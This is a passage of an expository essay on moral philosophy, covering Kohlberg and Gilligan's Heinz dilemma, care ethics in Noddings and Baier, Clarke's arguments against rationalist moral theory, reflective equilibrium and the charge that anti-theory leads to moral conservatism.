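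Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, so either answer could earn a high score. Someone at stage 1 might say that Heinz will go to prison, at stage 2 that he needs his wife, at stage 3 that a good husband would do it, and at stage 4 that society depends on people obeying the law. At stage 5 people appeal to basic rights, and at stage 6 to universal principles they have chosen for themselves. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6 because nobody in his long-term study reached it. To calculate a person's "moral maturity score", he multiplied each stage number by the percentage of their reasoning at that stage and added the results. Someone who reasoned 60 per cent at stage 3 and 40 per cent at stage 4 would get 60 × 3 + 40 × 4 = 340, out of a maximum of 500.

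Carol Gilligan, who worked with Kohlberg, compared two eleven-year-olds' answers in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Jake thought the case was "sort of like a math problem with humans" and reasoned that Heinz should steal the drug because life is worth more than property. Amy thought he shouldn't steal it, but that his wife shouldn't die either. If he went to prison, she might fall ill again with nobody to help her, so he and the druggist should talk until they found another way. Jake scored higher on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, about how these people could repair the relationships on which the woman's life depended.

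Larrabee's *An Ethic of Care* (1993) collected much of the debate that followed, including a reply in which Gilligan described the same children at fifteen. Amy had learned to solve the problem Jake's way, though she still had doubts about it, and she rose a full stage on Kohlberg's scale. Jake had begun to consider how things might look to the druggist, but his score did not rise. The scale was built on an assumption about which way of thinking is more mature, so its scores are not evidence that mature people reason from principles. Kohlberg had also based his stages on an all-male sample.

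A tester could fairly remind Amy that the druggist has already refused. If she answers only that they should talk again, she hasn't said what Heinz should do when talking fails. But then the test measures what people think once every other way out has closed, not how good they are at finding one. Anscombe had a similar objection to the hydrogen bomb case. Gilligan preferred to interview people about decisions they actually faced. She had planned to study Harvard students facing the Vietnam draft, and when the draft ended she turned to women who were considering an abortion.

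### How large is the sex difference?

Women do not in general score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale, though Gilligan's book persuaded many readers that they do. The psychologist Lawrence Walker reviewed the evidence in 1984, in a paper that Larrabee reprinted, and found that only 8 of 108 samples clearly favoured males. When he combined the results, there was a slight trend towards higher male scores, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 23 per cent of the time.

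Diana Baumrind, another psychologist, objected that Walker's methods tended to miss real differences, and that only the results for adults mattered. Four of his 21 adult samples favoured men, and none favoured women. But in most of those four, the women were mainly housewives, so education and work may explain the gap. The scoring method also affected the results. When one researcher rescored the same answers from her study by a newer method, the women's most common stage rose from 3 to 4, while the men's stayed at 4.

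Gilligan replied that her main claim concerned the kind of reasons people give, which Kohlberg's scores don't record. Jaffee and Hyde combined the available studies in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000) and found small differences. Women used care reasoning more, by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and men used justice reasoning more, by 0.19. If the scores follow a bell curve, a woman picked at random would use more care reasoning than a man picked at random about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) found a similar gap, 0.25 in women's favour, across 19 studies of moral sensitivity.

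Other findings fit poorly with the popular picture of rules as a male preoccupation. Gertrud Nunner-Winkler, also in Larrabee's collection, asked young people what they would do if an uncle forbade them to go out on a stormy night. Fourteen males and twelve females took details of the situation into account. Education made more difference than sex, with 42 per cent of the better educated doing so and only 16 per cent of the least educated. In the newer experiments that *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews, women were more sensitive than men to moral norms.

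These numbers are too small to support the idea of a separate women's morality. But Amy's answer would be just as good if boys gave it equally often, and Gilligan said she was describing a theme, not a gender. Govrin (2014), in *From ethics of care to psychology of care*, judged that the ethics of care was dying as moral psychology but prospering as an ethical theory. One reason for the decline was that psychologists had come to think people mostly reach moral judgments by intuition and find the reasons afterwards, which made both Kohlberg's scale and Gilligan's alternative look outdated.

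### Noddings against principles

In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) developed care into an ethic. She thought philosophers had presented ethics as if it were geometry, with principles as axioms and verdicts as theorems. She wrote that women faced with a hypothetical dilemma often ask for more information, and ideally would want to talk to the people involved and see their faces. She left open whether women do this more than men.

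Noddings gave two reasons for rejecting an ethics of principle. First, every principle has exceptions, so people who forbid killing also list the people they may kill. Second, principles divide us, because someone who thinks his principle is precious may look down on those who don't hold it, and may hurt them with a clear conscience. The history of religious wars provides plenty of evidence for this. But attachment to particular people can be just as deadly. Blood feuds usually start from love of a brother or a cousin, and a rule against revenge is one of the few things that can stop them.

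Noddings also rejected Hare's claim that moral judgments are universalizable. Suppose two boys have each stolen a bicycle, and one is ashamed while the other boasts. Their mothers should probably treat them differently. Hare would add the shame to the description of the case. Noddings was more interested in how the mother learns of the shame by attending to her son.

Noddings replaced principles with a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The relation is incomplete until the cared-for responds in some way, as a baby does by settling. Much of this caring is natural, as when a father gets up for a crying baby because he loves her. On the fifth night he may not feel much love, and must then rely on what Noddings called ethical caring, which comes from his memories of caring and being cared for and from his wish to be a caring person.

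Noddings held that this attitude is available to everyone. That seems optimistic about people whom nobody cared for as children, and Pincoffs's view has the same problem with people who were badly brought up. Noddings also described the commitment to sustain caring as the universal heart of her ethic, which sounds like a principle. But she didn't expect anyone to derive verdicts from it, as they might from the greatest happiness principle.

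### What Rawls borrowed from parents

Baier published "What Do Women Want in a Moral Theory?" in 1985, the same year as her essays on doing without normative theory. After reading Gilligan, she asked what moral philosophy by women would be like and answered that women were already writing it. She named Foot, Anscombe, Murdoch and many others, none of whom had produced a moral theory in the usual sense.

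She thought the theories men had built were mostly about obligation and depended on something they left out. A promise binds only a person who has learned to take promises seriously. Children generally learn this from people who love them, and parents who are strictly conscientious but unloving don't seem to teach it as well. So a morality of promises needs loving parents, but it cannot easily make love an obligation, because nobody can love on command and "ought" is supposed to imply "can".

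Baier applied the argument to Rawls, whose theory she considered the best of its kind. Rawls explained carefully how children in a just society would acquire a sense of justice, but he began by supposing that their parents love them. Baier called this taking out a loan on parental love. She anticipated the reply that every theory takes some facts of psychology for granted, and that there is no need to make good mothering a duty if it happens anyway. She answered by demanding open account books, meaning that a decent morality should acknowledge what it relies on. This is convincing when what a theory relies on burdens somebody, and people who bring up children often give up sleep, money and careers to do it. Baier remarked that if women began leaving newborn babies on their fathers' doorsteps, we would find out whether liberal morality could provide for its own survival.

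### Trust

Baier wanted a concept that would cover both love and obligation, and she proposed appropriate trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she described trust as accepting that another person could harm you while not expecting her to. Trusting someone is more than relying on her. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not let down, because they were relying on his habits, not his good will.

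Baier thought that trust usually involves one person trusting another with something and leaving her some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has betrayed the parents' trust, even if she meant well, because they trusted her only with the child. A contract wouldn't normally mention this limit, and a competent babysitter would understand it without being told.

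Baier argued that obligations involve trust too. If I have an obligation, other people may demand that I meet it and perhaps punish me if I don't, which gives them power over me. Either I can trust them to use that power properly or somebody must threaten them in turn, which raises the same question about whoever makes the threats. Baier concluded that threats can at most be a crutch for morality. Even if people could keep one another in check without trust for a while, as a follower of Hobbes might argue, they would still need someone to raise the next generation, and threats are of little use with babies.

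### Is care another theory?

Baier's title leaves this open. In the essay she allowed that a moral theory, in the widest sense, is just a consistent and fairly comprehensive account of morality, which could be assembled virtue by virtue, like a mosaic. The theories philosophers usually have in mind are more like vaults, with one stone holding up the rest.

Piper (2013) has a long chapter on Baier in *Rationality and the structure of the self*, first published in 2008, and argues there that trust is such a keystone. Baier used it to explain virtue, obligation and dealings between people of unequal power, and even suggested a categorical imperative of trust. But she also said she didn't want any one virtue to be supreme, and Piper quotes her wish for many virtues "more or less democratically ruling in our souls". Baier's position is still consistent, because she had rejected only systems of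 derived principles, and one can organise a great deal of moral philosophy around the question "Who should trust whom with what, and why?" without deducing the answers.

Piper's stronger objection, in *Baier's Hume*, is that trust depends on obligations. People can safely show their weaknesses to one another only if they owe one another tolerance and respect, so in Piper's view Baier hasn't replaced Kant. Baier could accept this dependence and add that obligation also depends on trust, since people who have never trusted anyone are unlikely to learn what they owe.

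In "Feminism, Ethics, and the Question of Theory" (1992), Margaret Urban Walker argued that feminist critics were attacking only one model of moral theory, which she called theoretical-juridical. On this model, morality is a compact set of law-like principles that anyone can apply to the facts to reach a verdict. Walker proposed studying morality instead as a practice in which people assign responsibilities and hold one another to account. For example, a family may assume that the daughter will look after her father. A philosopher using the theoretical-juridical model would ask what she ought to do. Walker would also ask how the job came to be hers and whether she could have objected.

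Later writers had fewer doubts about building systems. Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), treated care as a cluster of practices and values and extended it to politics and international relations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, Eva Feder Kittay added a third principle to Rawls's theory of justice, under which each person should care for others according to her capacity and social institutions should support those who do. This principle addresses Baier's complaint within a theory. The argument from care is therefore a strong objection to theories that ignore dependence, but not to having a theory.

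### Speaking for women

Baier admitted that her generalizations were rash, but she made them nearly impossible to refute by calling men who shared her discontent, such as MacIntyre, "honorary women". Piper, a Kantian, took offence. Baier had contrasted the outlook of "reflective" women with that of the men who accept Kantian and contractarian moralities, and in *Baier's Hume* Piper asked where this left the women who defend them: "Are we perhaps just not intelligent and reflective enough?" She also complained that Gilligan's sample was very narrow in race and class. The anthropologist Carol Stack, in a paper in Larrabee's collection, found that among Black Americans returning to the rural South, men and women shared a morality in which they paid close attention to context.

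Rorty, a much friendlier reader, pointed out in the London Review of Books that Baier could have made many of her points without mentioning gender, by contrasting Hume's view of persons with Kant's. Her audience would have thought this more professional. But her argument about Rawls would have lost something, because it concerns who has done the unpaid work of bringing up children. The argument requires no claim about how women think, so it would stand even if the meta-analyses had found no difference.

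### Care that keeps people in their place

Bill Puka, in another paper that Larrabee reprinted, suggested that the moral development Gilligan described was largely a way of coping with sexism. Gilligan's sequence runs from looking after oneself, through self-sacrifice, to a balance between the two. Puka read the middle stage as an attempt to survive by pleasing men, and noted that Gilligan had not observed any one woman passing through all three. If he is right, care ethicists may be praising an adaptation to bad treatment. Wilson (1988), in *Is a "Feminine" Ethic Enough?*, likewise argued that a caring attitude will not make an oppressive society moral.

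Baier had anticipated some of this. She wrote that exploitation, like fellowship, thrives on trust, and that one sign of proper trust is that it survives when both sides become conscious of it. Suppose a husband counts on his wife not to ask where the money goes. If she would stop trusting him once she saw what he was relying on, the trust was never sound. Baier even listed the "principled betrayal" of an exploiter's trust as a virtue. Her test cannot help a woman who knows what her husband is relying on and believes it is her lot. To judge that woman's situation, one needs to ask whether it is fair, as the political theorist Joan Tronto did when she described the "privileged irresponsibility" of people who can pay others to do their caring.

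### Strangers

An ethic built on close relationships may have little to offer people outside them. In 1984 Noddings thought that nobody can care for everyone, and that we have a weaker obligation to distant people when there is no hope that they will receive and respond to our care. This weaker obligation seems to apply to a starving child on another continent, through no fault of her own. Many readers found this unacceptable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Noddings later endorsed a stronger obligation to care *about* distant people, which can move us to seek justice for them even though we cannot care for them in person.

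Trust extends to people we don't love, and Baier observed that we ask strangers for directions and fall asleep beside them on trains. But we meet those strangers, whereas the starving child has not entrusted anything to the people who might help her. A utilitarian can say straight away that she matters because her hunger is as bad as a neighbour's. A care ethicist can say that she needs what every child needs, and that anyone who has looked after a child knows what that is. This may well be better than the utilitarian's argument at moving people to send money. But to decide how much they owe her when their own children also want things, they will need some view about what is fair to both.

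## What "theory" meant, and Clarke's three arguments, 1987

Whether a view about what is fair to both children counts as a moral theory depends on what "theory" means. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute used the word in several senses, and an argument that rules out a theory in one sense may not affect a theory in another. Stanley Clarke, who taught at Carleton University, thought the critics had overlooked this. In "Anti-Theory in Ethics" (*American Philosophical Quarterly*, 1987, volume 24; the Arabic translation wrongly gives 28), he stated their case more rigorously and asked which theories it refutes.

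### What the critics took a theory to be

Bernard Williams wrote in 1981 that there could not be an ethical theory, by which he meant a philosophical structure that, given some facts, would yield "a decision procedure for moral reasoning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, 2006). His *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) defines an ethical theory more broadly, as an account of ethical thought and practice that implies either that there is a general test for the correctness of basic ethical beliefs or that there cannot be one. The greatest happiness principle is such a test. On this definition, someone who holds that moral judgments only express feelings, and concludes that nobody could test them, also has an ethical theory.

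Williams avoided both positions. According to *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, he thought the question had to stay open because whether such tests are available depends on culture and period. He also complained that theorists assume we have too many ethical ideas, some of them prejudices, when our real problem is that we have too few. An admiring reviewer in The New York Review of Books warned that readers would have to suppress the obvious question of what should guide the development of ethical practices if people stop constructing theories.

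Clarke distinguished two senses of "theory". A rationalist theory consists of explicit principles from which one can deduce the right response in every case. A principle is explicit if everything that matters to its use in justification is in its wording or follows logically from it. Clarke cites Williams's 1985 book for this sense, although Williams's definition there does not mention deduction. In a coherentist theory, principles can be vague, and people justify them by showing how they fit into a network of other beliefs. For example, "season to taste" is not explicit in the way that "add five grams of salt" is, but an experienced cook can use it and explain why one soup needs more salt than another.

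Aoudjit lists twelve assumptions that anti-theorists attribute to moral theory. The major theorists accepted some of them and rejected others:

| Assumption | Who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Philosophers should organize morality around one main idea and look for timeless, universal principles | Kant and Mill, but not Ross |
| They can find these principles mainly without observation | Kant and Hare; Mill appealed to what people actually desire |
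| Ethical knowledge leaves out individuals' preferences and goals | Kant, roughly; utilitarians count everybody's |
| Judgment has no place in morality | Hardly anyone; Kant asked for judgement sharpened by experience |
| Morality is essentially knowledge, and emotions need controlling | Kant to some extent; Mill wanted people to cultivate their feelings |
| Everyone's interests deserve equal consideration | Kant and the utilitarians |
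| The person who chooses is solitary, and ties to society are secondary | Few said so, though many wrote as if it were true |
| Moral reasoning means deducing verdicts from principles | Many textbook writers |
| All values fit on a common scale | Classical utilitarians, but not Kant |
| Reason can resolve every moral conflict | Kant and Mill; Ross thought there was an answer but no procedure for finding it |
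| Experts with the right theory solve moral problems best | Some hospital ethicists; many theorists wanted a code that anyone could use |
| Ethics is about actions rather than character | Most theorists in emphasis, though Kant and Mill both wrote about virtue |

No major theorist accepted all twelve. Aoudjit concludes that the critics object to only one kind of theory, a system in which every judgment must follow from a central principle. The critics have theories themselves in a broader sense, since they all hold general views about how to understand morality.

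Clarke's definition of a rationalist theory also combines two things that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) keeps apart: a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of working out what to do. Even Bentham did not want people to apply the principle of utility in every case. A utilitarian might advise Anna to keep her promises without calculating, because people who calculate tend to conclude that what they already wanted is best for everyone. So the greatest happiness principle may be true even if nobody can deduce from it what to do. That would still disappoint anyone who hoped to use the principle, and Hare, for one, thought the purpose of moral principles was to guide action.

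### An argument borrowed from Chomsky

Critics usually claimed that moral theory was unnecessary, undesirable and impossible. Clarke concentrated on the claim that it was impossible, which he thought mattered most philosophically, and took his model from linguistics. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had tried to explain speech as responses that people learn through reinforcement. In 1959 Noam Chomsky objected that speakers constantly produce and understand sentences they have never met. Skinner's theory had to explain language, but the restrictions he placed on it prevented it from explaining one of the most obvious facts about language.

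A normative theory has to justify people's judgments and guide their actions rather than explain them. Clarke argued that such a theory is impossible if its own requirements prevent it from doing this. He thought three features of moral practice defeat a rationalist theory: the standards are vague, some conflicts have no right answer, and some virtues have no principles behind them.

### Vague standards

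A deduction needs premises with a definite meaning. But the standards people live by, such as the ban on killing, get much of their content from laws and customs, as Baier had argued. Clarke considered several ways a rationalist might deal with this problem.

A utilitarian like Mill can treat everyday standards as shortcuts that help people find the right answer more easily than the theory would. Clarke replied that the theory must then be able to reach those answers without the shortcuts, and that its principles are too abstract to do so. The utilitarian might say instead that the theory justifies the standards, which in turn justify particular judgments. He might show, for example, that people are happier with a rule against stealing. But whether a man steals by picking apples from a neighbour's branch that overhangs his garden depends on local property law, and an argument for having some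 rule against stealing does not justify that law. If the utilitarian defends the law with another principle, people will have to interpret that principle too, which raises the same problem. He could also require everyday standards to be as explicit as his principles, but then they would be equally hard to apply.

This argument works better against Kant than against Bentham. People word their maxims in the vocabulary of their institutions, so Kant's test gives no result without that vocabulary. Bentham's principle has content whatever the local customs are, and if he can't tell which law about overhanging branches would produce the most happiness, he may simply not know enough about the laws' effects. To refute him, Clarke would have to show that "happiness" is too vague to settle the matter even when all the facts are known. The word may well be that vague, since people disagree about whether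 a calm life is happier than an exciting one, but the argument from the ban on killing does not establish it.

### Sartre's student and Isabella

A rationalist theory must supply one right answer in each case, so it is impossible if some cases don't have one. Critics usually use examples to try to show that such cases exist. The most familiar is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Sartre thought that no general morality could tell him what to do. Kant forbids treating people merely as means, but the student would risk treating the soldiers fighting on his behalf that way if he stayed, and his mother that way if he left.

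Clarke found another example in a 1978 article by the philosopher Terrance McConnell, who took it from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Isabella is about to become a nun. Angelo, who is governing Vienna while the Duke is away, has condemned her brother Claudio to death for getting his fiancée pregnant, and he offers to spare him if Isabella will sleep with him. She must either give up her honour or fail her brother. In the play she soon decides that "More than our brother is our chastity." Some readers find this heartless, while others think she wrongs nobody by refusing to be blackmailed into sex. Shakespeare gives her another way out, the kind Anscombe thought philosophers' examples tend to exclude. The Duke, who has been watching in disguise, arranges for a woman whom Angelo once promised to marry to take Isabella's place in the dark.

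Clarke accepted that examples alone will not convince a rationalist, who can always say there is a right answer and the person in the story has failed to see it. Williams therefore considered how people feel afterwards. If the student joins the Free French and his mother dies alone, he will regret having failed her, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Williams thought this regret was justified because the student still had a duty to his mother after deciding to fight. If reflection had shown that his only real duty was to fight, he would have had no failure to regret.

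Clarke thought this was broadly true to moral experience, but he saw a weakness that McConnell had pointed out. A theorist need not claim that people always *know* their duty. The student may reasonably feel regret because he isn't sure he chose rightly, even if one of the choices was right.

Doubt can't be the whole explanation, though. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malory has promised to take Chris shopping but goes to help Sam, whose pipes have burst. Malory may be certain that this was right and still feel bad about letting Chris down. But the example doesn't support Williams either, because the burst pipes plainly mattered more than the shopping. If people can properly feel regret even when they knew the right answer, their regret doesn't show that a conflict had no right answer.

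Clarke took his explanation of why morality should contain insoluble conflicts from *Morality and Conflict* (1983) by the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire. Hampshire allowed that some principles, such as justice and benevolence, may rest partly on universal human nature. Other standards come from the particular ways in which a society has organized family life, friendship and sex, and he thought there was no ideally rational way to organize these, just as there is none to lay out a garden. When a community has many such standards, they will sometimes conflict. For example, a man who discovers that his oldest friend has been cheating the firm where they both work cannot be both loyal to his friend, which requires keeping quiet, and fair to their colleagues, which requires speaking up. Clarke saw no reason to assume that every conflict of this kind has a correct solution.

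A rationalist can answer that these conventions are mere customs and that only standards that rest on justice or utility are moral. Clarke thought it arbitrary to exclude other standards that people treat as moral, including many about sex.

Hampshire's account explains why conflicts are likely, but not why they should be insoluble. Traffic laws are conventions too, and drivers know that a police officer's signal overrides a red light. A community can also have customs about which custom gives way, and where it has none, a utilitarian will compare the consequences. Clarke must also claim that no principle has the authority to rank the conventions, which his opponents deny.

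### Virtues without principles

A rationalist has to explain each virtue as a disposition to follow independently justified principles. Honesty would then be a disposition to obey a rule about telling the truth, and people would admire it because the rule is good. Clarke thought this was plausible for justice or keeping promises but not for modesty. "Don't mention your achievements" is a poor rule for a surgeon whose patient asks how many of these operations she has done. Gentleness fits even less well because, as Baier argued, a gentle person adjusts to how the other person responds. In ordinary moral practice, "it was the gentle thing to do" can be a sufficient justification.

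A rationalist who denied that gentleness is a moral virtue because it has no principles would be assuming that moral virtues must have principles, which is the point in dispute. He would do better to give up the claim that each virtue consists in following a rule, which a consequentialist doesn't need to make.

### Can practice be wrong?

All three arguments depend on a comparison with Chomsky that is less exact than it looks. Chomsky could treat it as a fixed fact that people produce new sentences, but Bentham could ask people to change their morality, and he often did. If a practice contains vague standards, conflicting customs and virtues that nobody can explain, he may conclude that people should improve it. His theory fails Clarke's test only if it had to justify the existing practice.

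Clarke could answer that a reformer must start somewhere. Bentham expected his readers to agree that pain is bad, and he could not deduce that from anything more basic. But a theorist can start from some of people's judgments without justifying their whole practice, and remains free to revise the rest.

### Why reflective equilibrium escapes

This is roughly how reflective equilibrium works, and Clarke thought none of the three arguments worked against it. He relied on the wide version that the philosopher Norman Daniels set out in 1979, in which a person may revise her judgments, principles or background beliefs to make them cohere.

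A coherentist's principles can be vague, because she doesn't have to deduce her judgments from them. She can have separate theories of friendship and punishment without a third that covers both, so her outlook can contain conflicts she can't resolve. She can also include virtues without principles. Baier had written that norms in the form of virtues may be imprecise and "mutually referential, but not hierarchically orderable". Gentleness, for example, may require courage and self-respect, although none of the three ranks above the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Baier's sentence to illustrate the view that moral theory is impossible, whereas Clarke quotes part of it to show what a coherentist theory can include. Both readings can be right, because they use "theory" in different senses.

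Clarke defends theory here partly by requiring less of a theory. According to Sayre-McCord's *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (1985), many philosophers thought that coherence distinguished a real theory from a mere collection of principles, so they did not allow principles to conflict. Clarke's coherentist does allow it. This weaker requirement may leave anti-theorists unsure what they still object to and traditional theorists unsure what they have gained.

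### Noble's objections

Some critics also rejected coherentist theories, and Clarke thought that Cheryl Noble had made the fullest case in "Normative Ethical Theories" (1979). Her main claim was that people can get everything a moral theory is supposed to provide without one. Clarke agreed that moral theories, unlike scientific ones, don't explain phenomena by describing a hidden structure, but he thought they could justify judgments that people could not justify otherwise. Suppose a woman finds a dead friend's diary and doesn't know whether she may read it. She is sure that she should keep his secrets, and equally sure that his sister may read his old letters. If she can find an account of privacy that fits both judgments, she may be able to use it to decide what to do about the diary.

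Noble could say that the woman is only comparing cases, which people did long before there were moral theories. Cullity's *International Aid and the Scope of Kindness* (1994) gives this reply some support. Cullity argues that affluent people act wrongly if they contribute nothing to international aid, using only the kind of reasoning that belongs to kindness and justice, with no theory to justify it. Many people would have expected such a demanding conclusion to need a theory. Clarke might count this reasoning as coherentist theory, but then he and Noble agree about what people should do and differ only about what to call the reasoning.

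Noble's next objection was that theory threatens moral autonomy. Reflective equilibrium allows a principle to overturn a considered judgment, but Noble thought I should do what I judge to be right, whatever the theory implies. Clarke thought this objection was confused. If I decide on reflection that the principle gives better guidance, I have changed my judgment, and the new one is as much mine as the old. Otherwise, I keep my judgment and revise the principle. Clarke's reply seems right. A diner who thinks her bill is too high, then adds it up and finds it correct, is still judging for herself. Someone who obeys a principle while still thinking it gives the wrong answer does give up some autonomy, but she has not reached reflective equilibrium.

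Finally, Noble argued that principles add no justification to the judgments they organize. If the judgments have no independent claim to be true, a principle that summarizes them cannot justify further judgments. Clarke replied that no moral judgment is justified entirely on its own. He borrowed a point from Williams, who had defended the method by remarking that we start from our considered judgments because they are ours, not because we have separate grounds for thinking them true. A principle helps to justify a judgment by connecting it with others. The whole set could still be mistaken, but Clarke saw no other protection against that.

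This reply leaves a serious difficulty, because a person's moral judgments may agree mainly because she learned them from the same parents and teachers. Similarly, two witnesses' matching stories are good evidence if each saw the accident, but weak evidence if both read about it in the same newspaper. Wide reflective equilibrium helps somewhat, since she may learn from history or psychology that certain judgments came from prejudice. But it can't give the remaining judgments any credibility unless they had some to begin with.

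### Justified to whom?

Williams raised another problem for reflective equilibrium. A theorist who wants universal principles has to decide whose judgments to start from. A small group's judgments give him no basis for universal principles, and everybody's judgments will be too different to fit together.

Clarke answered that reflective equilibrium need not produce universal principles. Rawls had combined it with a social contract theory that seemed to have universal aims, and critics had confused the two. The method itself concerns one person's beliefs and extends to other people only if they make similar judgments. Some people judge in terms of sin, others in terms of taboo, duty or loyalty to their own group, and Clarke doubted that anyone could fit all these judgments into one coherent set.

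Clarke concluded that coherence justifies moral standards only to people who share the considered judgments behind them. Those people may use the standards to decide how to treat outsiders, but they haven't shown that the standards apply to outsiders. So moral theory is possible, but the justification it offers is ethnocentric. He still thought universal standards were a reasonable aim, but one people could reach only by coming to share enough of their lives. He thought common dangers such as nuclear war might lead them to do so. Even then, the standards would apply everywhere but not for all time.

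The conclusion depends on whether "universal" describes the people a principle covers or the people who have reason to accept it. In 1840 an American abolitionist might have had a coherent set of beliefs that included "Nobody may own another person". This principle covers slaveholders, and his other beliefs give him good reason to hold it, but they may give a slaveholder no reason to accept it. But a doctor who discovers that a well carries disease can be right about everyone who drinks from it, including those whose beliefs would never lead them to agree. Clarke might object that the doctor can test the water, while the abolitionist has no comparable test. That is a doubt about whether there are moral truths to discover, which reflective equilibrium does not settle.

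"Ethnocentric" also seems the wrong word. People who share someone's considered judgments need not belong to the same culture. An abolitionist in Boston probably had more in common with a Quaker in Birmingham than with a cotton merchant in the next street. People also don't need to agree at the start. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that a person who meets an appealing conception of justice "may well revise his judgments to conform to its principles". James Birney, an Alabama slaveholder, changed his mind in the 1830s, freed the people he held and ran for president as an abolitionist. But many slaveholders were unmoved by the same arguments, so Clarke is right that a theorist can't count on agreement.

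How much this matters depends on whom one has to convince. Cueni and Queloz argued that officials need only give reasons that make sense to their own community, so a town council can defend its parking charges by appealing to what residents already accept. If it had to convince every conceivable person, it would need very abstract considerations and end up with something like a traditional moral theory. Even Williams thought it reasonable to aim at an ethical theory under special conditions. The people would have to be committed to living together, more determined to agree than to express their different outlooks, unwilling to let one set of beliefs merely dominate, and in need of principles they could state publicly and use to settle later disputes.

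The town council need not worry about Clarke's conclusion, but it is more troubling for a government that wants to dam a river when the farmers downstream live in another country and have different ideas about who owns water. If the two sides share too few judgments, the government can use a coherentist theory to work out what would be fair by its own standards, but the theory may not provide any reasons the farmers would accept.

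An anti-theorist could accept all this. In 1989 Clarke and Simpson defined anti-theory as opposition to the claim that morality is rational only if people can formulate it in, or base it on, a system of universal principles (reproduced on the blog The Grice Club, 2020). Someone who holds a coherentist theory of Clarke's kind does not make that claim, so by this definition she can also be an anti-theorist.

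## The 1989 anthology and the charge of moral conservatism

Clarke and Simpson devoted the second half of their anthology, *Anti-Theory in Ethics and Moral Conservatism* (1989), to the worry that someone who gives up universal principles has nothing left with which to criticize her own society. Their introduction, "The Primacy of Moral Practice", bases morality on local practice and the perception of particular cases instead of on theory and rules.

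In the first half, seven philosophers make the case against theory:

- Annette Baier, "Doing Without Moral Theory?": people can deliberate well without a normative theory.
- Cheryl Noble, "Normative Ethical Theories": people can get whatever a normative theory is supposed to provide without having one.
- Bernard Williams, "The Scientific and the Ethical": the way the world is could explain why scientists come to agree, but it could not explain agreement in ethics in the same way.
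- John McDowell, "Virtue and Reason": no set of rules could contain everything a virtuous person knows.
- Martha Nussbaum, who later defended moral theory, "'Finely Aware and Richly Responsible'": acting well takes a fine perception of particular people, which novels can teach and general rules cannot replace.
- Stuart Hampshire, "Morality and Conflict": much of morality consists of the conventions of one way of life, and conflict between them is normal.
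- Richard Rorty, "Solidarity or Objectivity?": people can justify their beliefs only to a community that already shares many of them.

Five more discuss what follows if the critics are right:

- Michael Oakeshott, "The Tower of Babel": a morality of habit is healthier than one in which people consciously pursue ideals.
- Roger Scruton, "Freedom and Custom": people need customs in order to be free, because customs give their choices a meaning.
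- Charles Taylor, "The Diversity of Goods": people recognize several different kinds of good, and no single principle can do justice to them all.
- Alasdair MacIntyre, "Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science": people reason within traditions, and they can have good reasons to change a tradition that has failed.
- Sabina Lovibond, "Realism and Imagination in Ethics": shared standards make moral judgments true or false, but people can imagine living by different ones.

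Moral conservatism is the view that existing moral practice has an authority that abstract criticism cannot override. In *Moral Conservatism*, Simpson (1987) described it as a critique of modernity that is biased towards Aristotle and whose supporters respect the customs of different communities, distrust utopias and expect conflict to continue. Clarke and Simpson held that putting practice first does not commit anyone to political conservatism. For example, a shop steward who defends the old customs of a shipyard against a firm of consultants may well vote for the left.

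### The charge

The charge against the anti-theorists goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who criticizes a practice needs a standard to judge it by.
2. The only standards available to her are those of her own community's practice.
3. The standards of a practice cannot condemn that practice as a whole.
4. So nobody can condemn her own community's practice as a whole.
5. A practice that nobody can condemn as a whole is safe from serious reform.
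6. So, if the anti-theorists are right, existing moral practice is safe from serious reform.

Kant and Mill would reject line 2, since each thought he had a principle that did not depend on local custom. Anti-theorists find it harder to reject, and Clarke's conclusion that coherence justifies standards only to people who share certain judgments seems to invite the charge of moral conservatism. The contributors to the second half of the anthology reject different lines, and two of them accept the argument's conclusion.

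### A ban resting on neither justice nor utility

In his 1987 article, Clarke cited two standards of his own society, the bans on polygamy and homosexual acts. He wrote that people usually justified such bans by religious doctrine and that the bans rested on neither justice nor utility, but he still counted them as part of morality. Polygamy is a doubtful example, because many people oppose it as unfair to wives.

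Clarke was describing these bans, not defending them, just as an anthropologist can call a rule part of a people's morality and still think it a bad rule. But the second example is awkward for an anti-theorist. If a ban can belong to morality without any support from justice or utility, an opponent needs some objection other than the lack of that support.

This was a practical problem in 1987. Canada, where Clarke taught, had legalized most homosexual acts between adults in 1969, but about half of the American states still punished them. In 1982 a policeman in Atlanta walked into Michael Hardwick's bedroom, found him with another man and arrested them both. Georgia law allowed up to twenty years in prison. Hardwick challenged the law, and in 1986 the Supreme Court upheld it five to four, largely because such bans had a long history.

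### Conflict inside a tradition

Hampshire and Taylor give reason to reject line 5. A community's standards are separable, so people can use some to reform others, and over time they may change nearly all of them without ever condemning the whole.

Aristotle mentions an old law of the Greek city of Cyme under which a man accused of murder was guilty if the accuser could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses. A review of MacIntyre in The New York Review of Books discusses how the people of Cyme might come to give up this law. They could decide, without needing a moral theory, that it relied too much on bad evidence and fitted badly with their other beliefs about justice and the good life.

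An opponent of the ban on homosexual acts could argue in the same way. Americans also had a long tradition of keeping the police out of people's bedrooms, and the four dissenting judges appealed to it. Taylor's essay suggests a further argument, since personal integrity is one of the goods he discusses. The ban made many men lie to their employers, their parents and sometimes their wives, so someone who admires integrity has a reason to dislike it.

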